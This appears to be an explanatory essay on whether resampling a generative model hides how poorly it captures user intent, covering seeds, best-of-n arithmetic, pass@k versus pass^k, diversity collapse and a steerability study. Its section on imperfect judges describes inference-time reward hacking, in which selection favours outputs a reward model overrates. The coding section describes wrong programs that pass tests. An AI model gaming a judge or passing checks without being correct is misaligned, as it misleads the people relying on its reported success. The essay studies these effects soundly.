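# Steering a generative model or sampling it again: what each shows about whether the system captures what users intend

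## Two ways to get the output you want, and the claim that one hides a failure

Generative AI systems produce pictures, text, music or code from a description of what the user wants. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive AI Alignment*, call this interaction declarative because the user states an outcome and the system works out how to reach it. In an ordinary drawing program, by contrast, the user carries out each operation. A description rarely settles every detail, and the system fills the gaps partly at random. Users who dislike the first result can steer the system towards what they want, or they can ask again and keep whichever result they like best.

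A host wants a picture for a party invitation. It should show a fox in a rowing boat, low on the left so that the upper right stays empty for the date and address, and use only navy, cream and orange. The first picture puts the fox and the boat in the middle, under a pink sky. The host can type a correction, mark the sky with a brush, or upload an old card that has the right colours. Or the host can press "generate again", perhaps six more times, until a picture is good enough. The printed invitation may look the same either way, but a good picture on the seventh try may be due more to the number of tries than to how well the system captured what the host had in mind.

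### Why the same request gives different outputs

A *prompt* is the request the user gives the system, usually in words. Most of the image generators discussed here are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random part, so that the same prompt and seed give the same output, or nearly so. *Seeds*, a help page from the image-generation company Midjourney, compares the starting noise to static on a television screen. Users can lock the seed to any whole number between 0 and 4294967295; otherwise Midjourney picks a new one every time. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* also gives a change of seed as the reason two pictures differ when every other setting stays the same. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) explains that to get five pictures of tulips, one draws five independent samples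 of noise and runs the same prompt from each. Pressing "generate again" does this one picture at a time.

The random seed can affect the output a good deal. *Determinism of Randomness* (Yan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes large differences in composition, visual quality and faithfulness to the prompt from a change of seed alone, and speaks of a "seed lottery". *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection* (2026) lists missing and misplaced objects among the typical failures of a bad seed. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the starting noise also strongly influences the colour palette and the pose of objects, whatever the prompt. The host cares about layout and colour, so sampling again has a fair chance of helping.

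*VisualPrompter* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It tested two image models with five seeds, found almost no change in the scores, and concluded that seeds may affect layout but hardly affect content. However, those scores are averages over more than a thousand prompts. They can stay nearly constant even if results for single prompts vary widely, because lucky draws on some prompts offset unlucky draws on others. The host has only one prompt. If the conclusion about content holds for single prompts, retrying would be more likely to move a misplaced boat than to add a missing fox.

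Text works differently. A language model gives every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be part of a word) a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws from them. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the draw is; Anthropic's *Glossary* associates high values with more varied text and low values with more predictable text. As the programming site Real Python explains, the model divides each score by the temperature before converting it. With scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of word $i$ is

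$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model is choosing between only two words, with scores 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical text from one request to the next.

### Intent, resampling and steering

*Intent* means what a user wants from an output. It may be complete beforehand, as the host's is, or take shape while the user looks at results. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026) reports two experiments based on this difference. In one, participants had a target picture in front of them, and in the other they pursued a preference they had only in mind.

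Users have to express either kind through text, choices, ratings or other feedback before a system can act on it, according to the review *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* (2026). A good deal can be lost in the process. In the study in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people using the comparison system complained mainly that the pictures did not match their intent and that fine-grained designs were hard to achieve. People who first answered visual questions often said the questions brought up details they had overlooked. So a poor first picture may result from something the user left out or had not yet decided, rather than from a failure of the system.

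*Resampling* means giving the same system the same or nearly the same request again to get a different random output. *Best-of-n* means drawing n outputs and keeping the one judged best. The judge is the user unless another is named, so the host who looks at seven pictures and keeps one has done best-of-7. *Steering* is any action by a user or developer that changes which outputs the system is likely to produce. *Fine-grained control* is steering that changes one chosen aspect and leaves the rest as it was, such as making the sky navy while keeping the same fox in the same boat.

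The target-picture experiment in *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* compared the two routes. Participants guided the system through several rounds of simple feedback or, in one comparison condition, just picked the closest match from the first pool of candidates. The guided pictures were structurally closer to the target. Part of this gain may come from the extra draws rather than the steering, since several rounds also showed participants more pictures.

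### The controls that products offer

*Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2023) sorts controls into generic ones, ones specific to a technology, and ones specific to a domain such as chemistry or music. For the host, the important difference between controls is how much of the user's intent each can express.

General controls include the number of outputs (between 1 and 10 images per request in OpenAI's API), the seed and the temperature. They widen, narrow or fix the range of outputs, but contain no information about foxes or navy. They are steering in a weak sense at most, and are mainly useful for making resampling cheaper or more varied. Midjourney also recommends locking the seed while testing changes to a prompt, as one would hold a condition constant in an experiment. Some products are removing temperature control. According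 to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets the temperature to anything but the default.

Task-specific controls convey more of what the user wants. Weisz and colleagues describe sliders that set the torso length or neck rotation of a three-dimensional animal, and molecule generators that accept a desired weight or solubility. Reference images are also controls of this kind. But a constraint may only filter the results and hide those that fail, rather than shape what the model generates. If the host ticked a box for "navy, cream and orange only" and the system discarded every other picture, the host would appear to be steering the model, but the system would be doing best-of-n sampling with a program as the judge.

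The remaining group lets users work on the output itself. Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications*, distinguish this direct manipulation (dragging, connecting, resizing) from prompting, selecting and adjusting parameters. In 2023 Weisz's group contrasted coding assistants, where programmers fix a suggestion in place, with image generators that offered a gallery and left the editing to Photoshop. That gap has narrowed. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* tells users to circle an object, ask the model to "change only X" and list what must stay the same. In its worked example, two models turn a circled vase cobalt blue and keep the dried stems in it. The guide still advises comparing the rest of the picture with the original and, where part of it must stay identical to the pixel, pasting the approved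 edit back into the old picture. This suggests that OpenAI does not rely on the model to leave everything else unchanged.

Many sessions combine steering and resampling. Midjourney's "variations" command lets a user choose one picture and ask for more like it, which Terry's group calls a coarse way of refining a request. The user steers by choosing the picture, and the system then generates new samples based on it.

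### Being controllable and being aligned with intent

A system can respond well to correction even though its first output isn't what the user intended, and the reverse also happens. The table shows the four combinations for the invitation.

| | Corrections work | Corrections fail or spoil something else |
|---|---|---|
| **First picture close to intent** | The boat is in the right place; asking for a navy sky gives a navy sky | The boat is in the right place; asking for a navy sky also produces a different fox |
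| **First picture far from intent** | The boat is in the middle under a pink sky; two corrections put it right | The boat is in the middle under a pink sky; corrections make no headway, and only a new draw helps |

A host who only presses "generate again" never learns which column the system belongs in. The first picture gives some evidence about the row, but someone who sees only the seventh picture lacks that evidence too.

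Terry and colleagues divide the alignment of an interactive system into three parts, which can be used to locate each failure. The parts match the steps of giving input, running the system and assessing the output. *Specification alignment* is agreement on what the system should produce. *Process alignment* is the user's ability to control or influence how the system produces it. *Evaluation alignment* means helping the user check and understand the result.

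The pink sky is a specification failure if the host asked for navy. If the host forgot to mention the sky, it is still a specification problem, but a clarifying question could have solved it. Terry's group includes later refinement in specification alignment, so a system that starts badly but responds to correction still achieves it, only late. If the system resists correction, it may be misreading the correction, which is another specification failure, or the interface may give the host no way to keep the fox unchanged while changing the sky, which is a process failure. Midjourney's "chaos" setting, which affects how diverse the pictures are, shows how limited process control can be. Users can set a value but aren't told beforehand what it will do to their pictures.

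An evaluation failure would occur if the host printed the invitation without noticing that the boat has three oars. Terry's group sees less need for special help with checking pictures than with checking code, because pictures are quick to check and code can take extensive work. How well resampling works also depends on evaluation, since a user who keeps the best of seven results has to be able to tell which one is best.

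They also separate interpreting intent from executing it well. A photorealistic picture has low specification alignment if it leaves out requested details, and a picture that contains everything requested can still be badly drawn. A host who retries because the fox looks clumsy is working around a weakness that has little to do with intent, unlike one who retries because the boat is in the wrong place.

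### The masking claim

The *masking claim* is that judging a system by the output users keep after several tries overstates how well it captures their intent. It runs as follows:

1. People judge the system's success by the output that the user keeps.
2. The output that the user keeps is the best of several.
3. The best of several tends to improve with more draws, even if the system interprets the request no better than before.
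4. So the kept output overstates how well the system captures intent.

The first premise is about other people's habits, and it may hold for a gallery of finished pictures but not for a company that counts every attempt. The second assumes that users can recognise the best picture and will bother to compare. Many will stop at the first one that is good enough, which is still selection, though less strict. The third is mostly arithmetic and depends on how much the samples vary and how often a good one comes up. Sampling again changes neither the prompt nor the model, so the system's interpretation does not improve. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, distinguish flaws in an output from mismatches between what users intend, what they write and what comes out, and argue that the mismatches would remain even if a more polished model removed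 the flaws.

The masking claim holds only if "captures intent" in the conclusion means that the system tends to produce what the host wants when asked. By that standard, one good picture in seven is a poor record. But the phrase could mean only that the wanted picture is somewhere in the *producible set*, all the outputs the system can generate. In that case, best-of-n is a sensible way to look for the picture, and the kept picture doesn't overstate what the system can do.

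The claim that resampling hides a failure also requires someone who doesn't see the failure. The user, who pressed the button seven times, is the least likely to miss it. An evaluator who sees only the finished invitation is more likely to. Some evaluations make this selection part of the score. Under the pass@k metric, which Weisz and colleagues describe for programs that translate code, a model gets k attempts and succeeds if any of them passes the tests. This fairly measures whether k attempts are enough, but it misleads readers who take it for the quality of a single attempt. *When Optimization Meets Human Intent* warns of a further problem with automated judges, whose scores may rest on the same assumptions as the objective the system was optimised for.

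Evaluators who score a single answer per prompt avoid the selection problem but can miss resistance to correction entirely. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) made Terry's three kinds of alignment part of a scoring scheme, which two outside coders applied to eleven benchmarks, mostly for chatbots and other language models. None of the benchmarks measured whether an output helps users check it. Only one received partial credit for user control over the process, and it did not score that control directly. Because the audit examined what benchmarks measure rather than how well models perform, it shows where a failure could go unnoticed but doesn't establish that any model has one.

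Whether a developer knows about the discarded attempts depends on what the developer counts. One who counts only downloads sees one success whether the host pressed the button once or seven times. OpenAI advises developers who move to its newer image models to track retries and the cost per accepted image, and those who do so have a record of the discarded attempts too.

Two objections challenge the claim directly. One is that users notice their own retries and rate the system lower because of them. Cohoon (2026) interviewed researchers and technologists who were tired of reworking their requests, one of whom would sometimes "just rather do it myself". But they were revising prompts and going back and forth, which takes more effort than pressing a button, so it is less clear that retrying with a button would also lower users' opinion of the system.

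The other objection is that the user may want to browse. Weisz and colleagues distinguish optimisation, where the user wants an output that meets certain criteria, from exploration, where the user wants ideas and possibilities. Their 2023 principles treat the variety of outputs as a core strength of generative systems. A host with no fox in mind, who wants to see what a party invitation might look like, could go through thirty pictures without the system having failed at anything. The retry count would still look worse than it would for the host who knew exactly where the boat should go.

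## What keeping the best of several draws can and cannot do

### How retrying closes the gap between two systems

Suppose the host can tell at a glance whether a picture will do, and each picture has the same chance p of being acceptable, whatever the earlier ones looked like. One draw fails with probability 1 − p. Since the probabilities of independent events multiply, all n draws fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one acceptable picture in n draws is therefore

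$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Take two image generators, one that satisfies the host on 20% of draws and one that does so on 60%.

| Draws | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| 2 | 36% | 84% | 48 |
| 5 | 67.2% | 99.0% | 32 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 99.99% | 11 |
| 20 | 98.8% | over 99.99% | 1 |

The gap between the systems' success rates grows with the second try, which helps the stronger system more, and then shrinks. Someone who only learns whether the host got an acceptable picture within ten tries would see success rates of 0.893 for the weaker system and 0.9999 for the stronger one. The systems still differ in how many draws the host needs. If each draw has probability p of being acceptable, a host who keeps going until one is acceptable needs 1/p draws on average, which is 5 with the weaker system and about 1.7 with the stronger one. To have a 95% chance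 of success, the host needs to allow for 14 draws with the weaker system and 4 with the stronger one.

Pictures also differ in quality, and drawing more of them brings diminishing returns. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that the best of n draws beats a single fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time. For ten draws that is 10 in 11, since each of the eleven pictures is equally likely to be the best.

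### What selection cannot reach

Best-of-n can only select from the n outputs the system has drawn. If the system produces a particular output with probability π, the chance of seeing it at least once in n draws is 1 − (1 − π)^n, which is never more than nπ. Selection can therefore make an output at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw. A composition that appears once in a million draws will be selected, on average, at most once in 100,000 rounds of best-of-10, even with a perfect judge. Steering is not limited to a factor of n, because a sketch or a correction can make a very rare composition common.

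The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the overall shift. To calculate it, one divides each output's probability after selection by its probability before, takes the logarithm, and averages over the outputs that selection returns. For best-of-n, with natural logarithms,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The bound is 0.64 for four draws and 1.40 for ten. Converted back from logarithms, selection makes the kept output, on a geometric average, at most about 1.9 times as likely as before with four draws and 4.1 times with ten. Beirami and colleagues showed that the expression, which earlier papers had treated as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound and can be far too high. If a system has only two possible outputs, equally likely, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however many draws the user makes.

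The limit matters most when a request has many parts. Suppose the invitation has ten yes/no requirements, and each picture has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one. A picture meets all ten with probability (1/2)^10, so the host needs 1,024 draws on average. If the host can instead redraw one feature at a time and leave the rest unchanged, each requirement takes two tries on average, or about 20 for all ten. The host is still resampling, but needs fewer tries because each redraw keeps what is already right, which requires fine-grained control.

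*CoBind* (2026), a paper on image prompts with several objects, uses the same multiplication as an approximation but notes that real requirements are not independent. The pattern still appears in practice. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) tested an image model on 800 prompts that combine objects, counts, attributes and spatial relations. With one picture per prompt, the model scored 79% on individual requirements but only 34% on whole prompts. Generating 32 pictures per prompt and having another model pick the best raised the whole-prompt score to 41.6%.

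The paper's own method, EPIC, turns the prompt into a fixed list of requirements and checks each one separately. It edits the picture where a fault is local, such as a wrong colour, and usually generates a new one where the layout is wrong. EPIC scored 71.5%, much higher than best-of-32, with fewer than half as many runs of the image model (13.6 per prompt on average). The scores are averages of a judge model's confidence, not exact shares of successful pictures. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping the good parts of a picture, because EPIC has a more detailed checker than best-of-32.

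### Why an average success rate can mislead

The formula describes one user with one request, and it can be badly wrong if p is an average over many users. If every user has p = 0.25, 94% of them get an acceptable output within ten draws. Now suppose half the users have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0, because the system never produces what they want. The average is still 0.25, but only 50% of users get an acceptable output within ten draws, and more draws would hardly change that. A gallery of kept pictures would look equally good in both cases, because it would include nothing from the users the system cannot serve.

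Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this error is always an overestimate. If p is a user's chance of success on one draw, the chance of failing n times is (1 − p)^n. This is convex in p for two or more draws, so its average across users with different values of p is higher than its value at the average p. Putting an average success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^n therefore gives an upper bound on the share of users who get at least one success. As the number of draws grows, the actual share approaches the proportion of users whose p is above zero.

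They also analysed a log in which a small language model attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times. About 27% of the attempts were correct. If every problem had been equally hard, the model would have answered practically all of them correctly at least once, but it did so for only 88%.

Differences in difficulty between problems also slow the gains from more draws. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the failure rate on any single problem falls exponentially with the number of draws, so each halving takes the same number of extra draws. But the average failure rate across problems follows a power law, so halving it requires multiplying the number of draws by a fixed factor. That factor is four if the average failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws.

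### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k, which needs only one success in k attempts, measures what a user with a reliable way of checking could obtain. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that deal with customers, introduced a stricter counterpart called pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. For a task with success rate p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

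If each draw independently succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) is above 0.999, and the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is about 0.17. An airline's customer cannot pick the best of eight refund decisions, so pass^8 is more relevant there. Pass@8 may be enough for someone who is making one invitation and looks at every draft.

Evaluators estimate both from a batch of n trials with c successes, by asking what would happen if they picked k of those trials at random:

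$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k \approx \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If eight of ten trials succeed and k = 3, the estimated chance that at least one of three trials succeeds is 1, because only two trials failed. The estimated chance that all three succeed is 0.47, the share of possible sets of three that contain no failure.

Recent agents still succeed at least once in several attempts much more often than they succeed every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores drop by a factor of two to three from pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) to pass^3 (success in all three). *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports that GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 54% and a pass^3 of 31% on a group of 48 tasks.

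If the 48 tasks had been equally hard, a pass@3 of 54% would imply a success rate of about 23% per attempt, and the agent would have succeeded in all three attempts on only about 1% of them. It did so on nearly a third, so the tasks must differ a great deal in difficulty. It failed nearly half of them every time, and retrying made a difference only on the remaining 23%. A small gap between pass@3 and pass^3 can also mean that a system fails consistently, as on another group of 18 tasks where the agent never succeeded and both metrics were zero.

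*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a sign that a system can produce some solutions but doesn't produce them consistently. For an image generator, this would mean that it can produce the picture the user wants but seldom does so in response to the request. The paper adds that pass@k neither predicts nor limits how well the system would do after further training, so a high pass@k doesn't show that the weakness on single attempts would be easy to fix.

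### When the draws resemble one another

Draws can be independent and still look alike. Throws of a die with a six on five of its faces are independent, but most of them come up six. The formula still holds, with p at 5/6 for someone who wants a six and at most 1/6 for someone who wants another number. Bay and Yearick found something similar in their log of 500 problems. Running the model again in a separate session barely changed its success rate on a given problem, as one would expect of independent draws. Yet the 256 answers to a typical problem amounted to only about thirteen different ones, in a calculation that gave less weight to rare answers.

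The range of answers can be even narrower for open-ended requests. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to each of 25 language models, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2 on this measure, though answers to the same request would score higher anyway because they share a topic. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models produced one large cluster of answers around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Someone who wanted a different image would gain little from asking again or switching to another model.

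Post-training seems to be part of the cause. In this stage, which follows a model's initial training on text, developers teach the model to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through this stage, generating 16 answers to each prompt. The 16 answers had about 3.4 distinct meanings before post-training and about 1.8 afterwards. On a set of school mathematics problems, they had 1.3 afterwards. The wording stayed as varied or became more so, so a user could easily mistake paraphrases for alternatives.

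Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the narrowing remained on one coding benchmark. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained, so most of what the model lost there was variety among correct answers.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that post-training reveals and amplifies this similarity but doesn't create it. They took a base model, before any post-training, and trained it on about a thousand examples. Some taught it the form of a metaphor, but none used the topics they later tested. The model still favoured particular images for most of those topics. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and 48% of the resulting metaphors about time still used a river. Five to seven copies of that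 example were enough to teach the comparison, so the preference is strong but not fixed. The dispute over when the alternatives became rare matters to developers who want to restore variety, but it makes little difference to users.

Image generators have a similar problem. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, note that current models often produce homogeneous pictures, and they designed a way for people to rate variety in a named attribute, such as the colour of an apple. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, traced the problem in recent models to an early stage of generation, when the spatial average of the model's internal features quickly becomes nearly the same whatever the seed. This limits how far the pictures can diverge later. Weakening that average early on made the pictures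 more varied, and they still matched the prompt. Seeds can differ in how well a picture turns out without differing much in its overall conception, so this finding need not contradict the "seed lottery" that Yan's group described. How much seeds differ also depends on the model.

A host whose idea of a fox in a boat is close to what the model usually produces will probably be happy with the first picture, but a host with an unusual idea may generate thirty pictures and get thirty versions of the usual one. The masking claim is also weaker when the pictures vary this little, because the best of thirty near-copies is hardly better than the first, so choosing it can't much overstate how well the model captures what the host intends.

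### When the judge makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the judge recognises an acceptable output whenever one appears. Users know their own taste, but software often selects an output before they see anything. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) describes the simplest version for images, which is to generate from many random starting noises, score the results with a model and keep the highest-scoring one. For text, the judge is often a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

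A judge's score is partly quality and partly error. Choosing the highest of many scores favours good outputs, but also outputs that the judge overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the item. The chance that an output is chosen because of the judge's error rises with the number of draws.

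*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) was an early study of the effect. It used one fixed reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. As selection by the imitations grew stronger, the fixed model's scores for the chosen outputs first rose and then fell.

Khalaf and colleagues show that, under fairly general assumptions, true quality can follow only four patterns as draws increase: it keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n with an imperfect judge can get worse once n passes a threshold. They also show that the best achievable result depends on both the judge's error and how readily the underlying model produces good answers. They designed a selection method whose quality does not fall as draws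 increase. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) offers another method that provably removes the problem but may be too cautious in practice.

The number of draws worth making also depends on how much data the judge was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and let them choose among up to 8,192 answers. The greatest gain in quality grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Beyond a certain point, extra draws are useless without a better-trained judge. Like the 2022 study, this one used a large reward model in place of people.

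A judge can also do well in general and still fail to pick the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers, the best of which has a true quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the top mark, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. Such a judge might still be excellent at telling easy prompts from hard ones. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that language models acting as judges picked a verified research answer less often when it appeared with several flawed alternatives than when it appeared with one. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a random guess is also less likely to be right with more candidates.

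With images, how a product sets its pass mark also matters. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate What You SHIP*, studied systems that draw up to 16 pictures and release one only if it passes an automatic check. When they set the pass mark by looking at individual pictures, the released pictures had an average error of 0.310, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a second judge. When they set it by running the whole search and checking the pictures it released, the error fell to 0.162. With up to 16 tries, a difficult prompt has more chances to produce a bad picture that passes the check, so pictures for such prompts make up more of what the system releases. A stricter mark also leaves more users with no picture.

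### Coding agents and what the tests leave out

Programming is the most favourable case for best-of-n. An agent can make several attempts at the same bug in parallel and run the project's tests on each, so the developer sees only a version that passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that a model fixed 15.9% of the issues in a standard set of software bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Where no automatic check existed, common ways of choosing among the answers stopped improving after several hundred samples.

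The mathematics log also showed a large difference between finding a correct answer and choosing it. A correct answer appeared somewhere among the 256 attempts for 88% of the problems, but Bay and Yearick report that the most common answer was correct for only 45%.

Even the coding result falls well short of what the formula predicts. If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, so the 44% left unfixed were probably bugs that this model could hardly ever fix.

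Wrong code can also pass tests. Suppose a model writes a correct program on 20% of attempts and a wrong one that passes the tests on 5%. A developer who resamples until something passes will get a correct program 80% of the time, however many attempts it takes, so resampling can't match a stronger model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this limit on two benchmarks by running programs that had passed the original tests against much larger hidden test sets. Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that turned out to be wrong.

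They then counted each wrong program as a harm. Harder problems take more attempts and produce more false passes, so extra attempts could do harm even if computing were free. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and for a weak model it could be zero if a bug did more harm than a correct program did good. The models dated from 2024 or earlier. Stronger ones should need fewer attempts and produce fewer false passes, but the limit applies to any model whose wrong answers sometimes pass.

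A test suite also covers only part of what a developer wants. Suppose a request has ten independent requirements, each met half the time, and the tests cover six. An agent will need 64 attempts on average to pass. The accepted program is no more likely than any single attempt to meet the other four requirements, so it meets all four only one time in sixteen.

In practice, the unchecked requirements may not be independent of the checked ones. Stroebl and colleagues specified a naming style in the prompt and measured how well programs followed it, along with their comments and the length of their lines and functions. Wrong programs that passed the tests did worse on all these measures than correct programs. A developer can add naming rules and line lengths to the automatic checks, but simplicity and modularity are harder to test, so someone still has to read the code to judge them.

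## Asking users to recreate a picture the model has already made

Calculating the odds of success over repeated draws requires a system's success rate but doesn't explain why that rate is high or low. If a host has pressed "generate again" thirty times without getting a fox in a rowing boat in three flat colours, the image generator may be unable to draw one, or it may be able to but hardly ever do so in response to what the host types. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) ruled out inability by having a model generate a picture, showing it to someone, and asking that person to get the same model to make it again.

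### Splitting a user's shortfall into two gaps

Let $X$ be all possible outputs, such as all pictures of a certain size, and let $S_m$ be the producible set of a model $m$, meaning the outputs in $X$ that it can generate. A reward function $r$ gives each output a number for how well it serves one user with one purpose. The host's $r$ gives a high number to an orange fox low on the left and a low number to anything with a pink sky. For any set of outputs $A$, $r_A^*$ is the highest reward in the set. So $r_X^*$ is the reward of the best possible picture, and $r_{S_m}^*$ is the reward of the best picture this model can make. Lastly, $h(m,r)$ is the output that a user with reward function $r$ actually ends up with. The user's shortfall then has two parts:

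$$r_X^* - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{r_X^* - r_{S_m}^*}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r_{S_m}^* - r(h(m,r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

Suppose the ideal invitation is worth 10 points to the host, the best one the model can make is worth 9, and the host ends up with one worth 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A model that could draw more kinds of pictures would gain this host at most 1 point, while a better way of directing the existing model could gain up to 4.

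Neither gap is enough on its own to judge a model. A model that always draws the same picture has no steerability gap, because every user gets the best it can do, but hardly anyone would want to use it. A model that can draw everything has no producibility gap, but its users may still get very bad pictures.

Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing what users want and searching the whole producible set for the picture that suits them best. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by assigning participants a goal picture $x_g$ sampled from the model. They define the reward as $r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$, where $d$ is the distance between two pictures as other people judge it. The highest possible reward is zero, for a perfect copy. The model has already made $x_g$, so this reward is achievable within its producible set and the producibility gap is zero. The remaining shortfall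 is $d(x_g, h(m,r))$, the distance between the goal and the participant's picture.

The symbol $h$ covers the whole session, including how many attempts the user gets. With enough attempts, a user could eventually get any picture the model has some chance of producing, and the steerability gap would close even though the model followed directions no better. A steerability score therefore means little without the number of attempts, which was five in the main study.

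### Ten image models, five attempts each

The study covered ten text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2024: four versions of Stable Diffusion, two of OpenAI's DALL-E, two of Flux, and one each of Ideogram and Photon. To make each goal picture, the researchers gave a model a random caption from a collection of image descriptions. Participants saw the picture but not the caption or the seed. They had five attempts to recreate it, and saw each result before revising their prompt. The 277 participants made 2,770 attempts at 554 goal pictures. Other people provided 18,550 ratings.

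The raters imagined trying to make the goal picture and getting the participant's picture instead. They would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the attempts, very dissatisfied with 27%, and very satisfied with only 10%. When they compared the fifth attempt with the first, they found the fifth closer to the goal 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51% for one Stable Diffusion model to 74% for Photon.

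In 62% of cases, the participant's fifth attempt was closer to the target picture than the first. Luck alone would give 50%, because the comparison uses the fifth attempt whether or not it was the participant's best. Participants therefore made some progress, but in 38% of cases four rounds of revision failed to bring them closer.

Raters also judged whether each prompt better described the goal picture or the picture it had generated. They chose the goal for 54% of first prompts and 62% of fifth prompts. If the host writes "boat low on the left", and the boat is there in the goal but in the middle of the generated picture, the words were adequate and the model didn't follow them. Vafa and colleagues take the figures as evidence that this happens often. However, if raters had to choose one picture, prompts that fitted both equally well would also score about 50%, and the reported standard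 error for first prompts is 7 percentage points. The figure for fifth prompts is better evidence, because by then participants had seen what was missing and had four chances to put it into words.

Participants couldn't control some of the difference between their pictures and the goal, because even the original caption would have produced a different picture with a new seed. In a further survey, participants could choose the seed as well as the prompt. Their pictures had an average similarity to the goal of 0.674, compared with 0.672 for participants who couldn't choose the seed, which is not a significant difference. But they didn't know which seed had produced the goal and had only five tries to guess it among billions, so the most they could do was keep a seed whose style looked right.

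Another experiment shows that seeds do matter. Vafa and colleagues restricted one Stable Diffusion model to one, two or three seeds. With a single seed, every attempt used the seed that had produced the goal picture, and participants came closer to that picture than they did with the unrestricted model. The restriction also made the model worse at matching pictures from other families of models, so steerability rose while producibility fell. The paper gives no score for the original captions run with fresh seeds, which would have shown how close a perfectly worded prompt can come and how much of the steerability gap comes from random variation.

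Comparing models is also difficult because each has its own goal pictures. If a model's pictures for a given prompt all look much alike, someone who finds roughly the right words will get a picture close to the goal, so the model could seem steerable only because its pictures lack variety.

A smaller study applied the same idea to five language models. Each model rewrote a news headline in a particular style, and participants, who saw both versions, tried to get the model to produce the rewrite again. They could not use words that appeared only in the rewrite, so they could not dictate it. One participant had to turn "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night" into "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The model's first attempt contained "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". Its fifth contained neither phrase, although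 the participant's instructions were several times longer by then.

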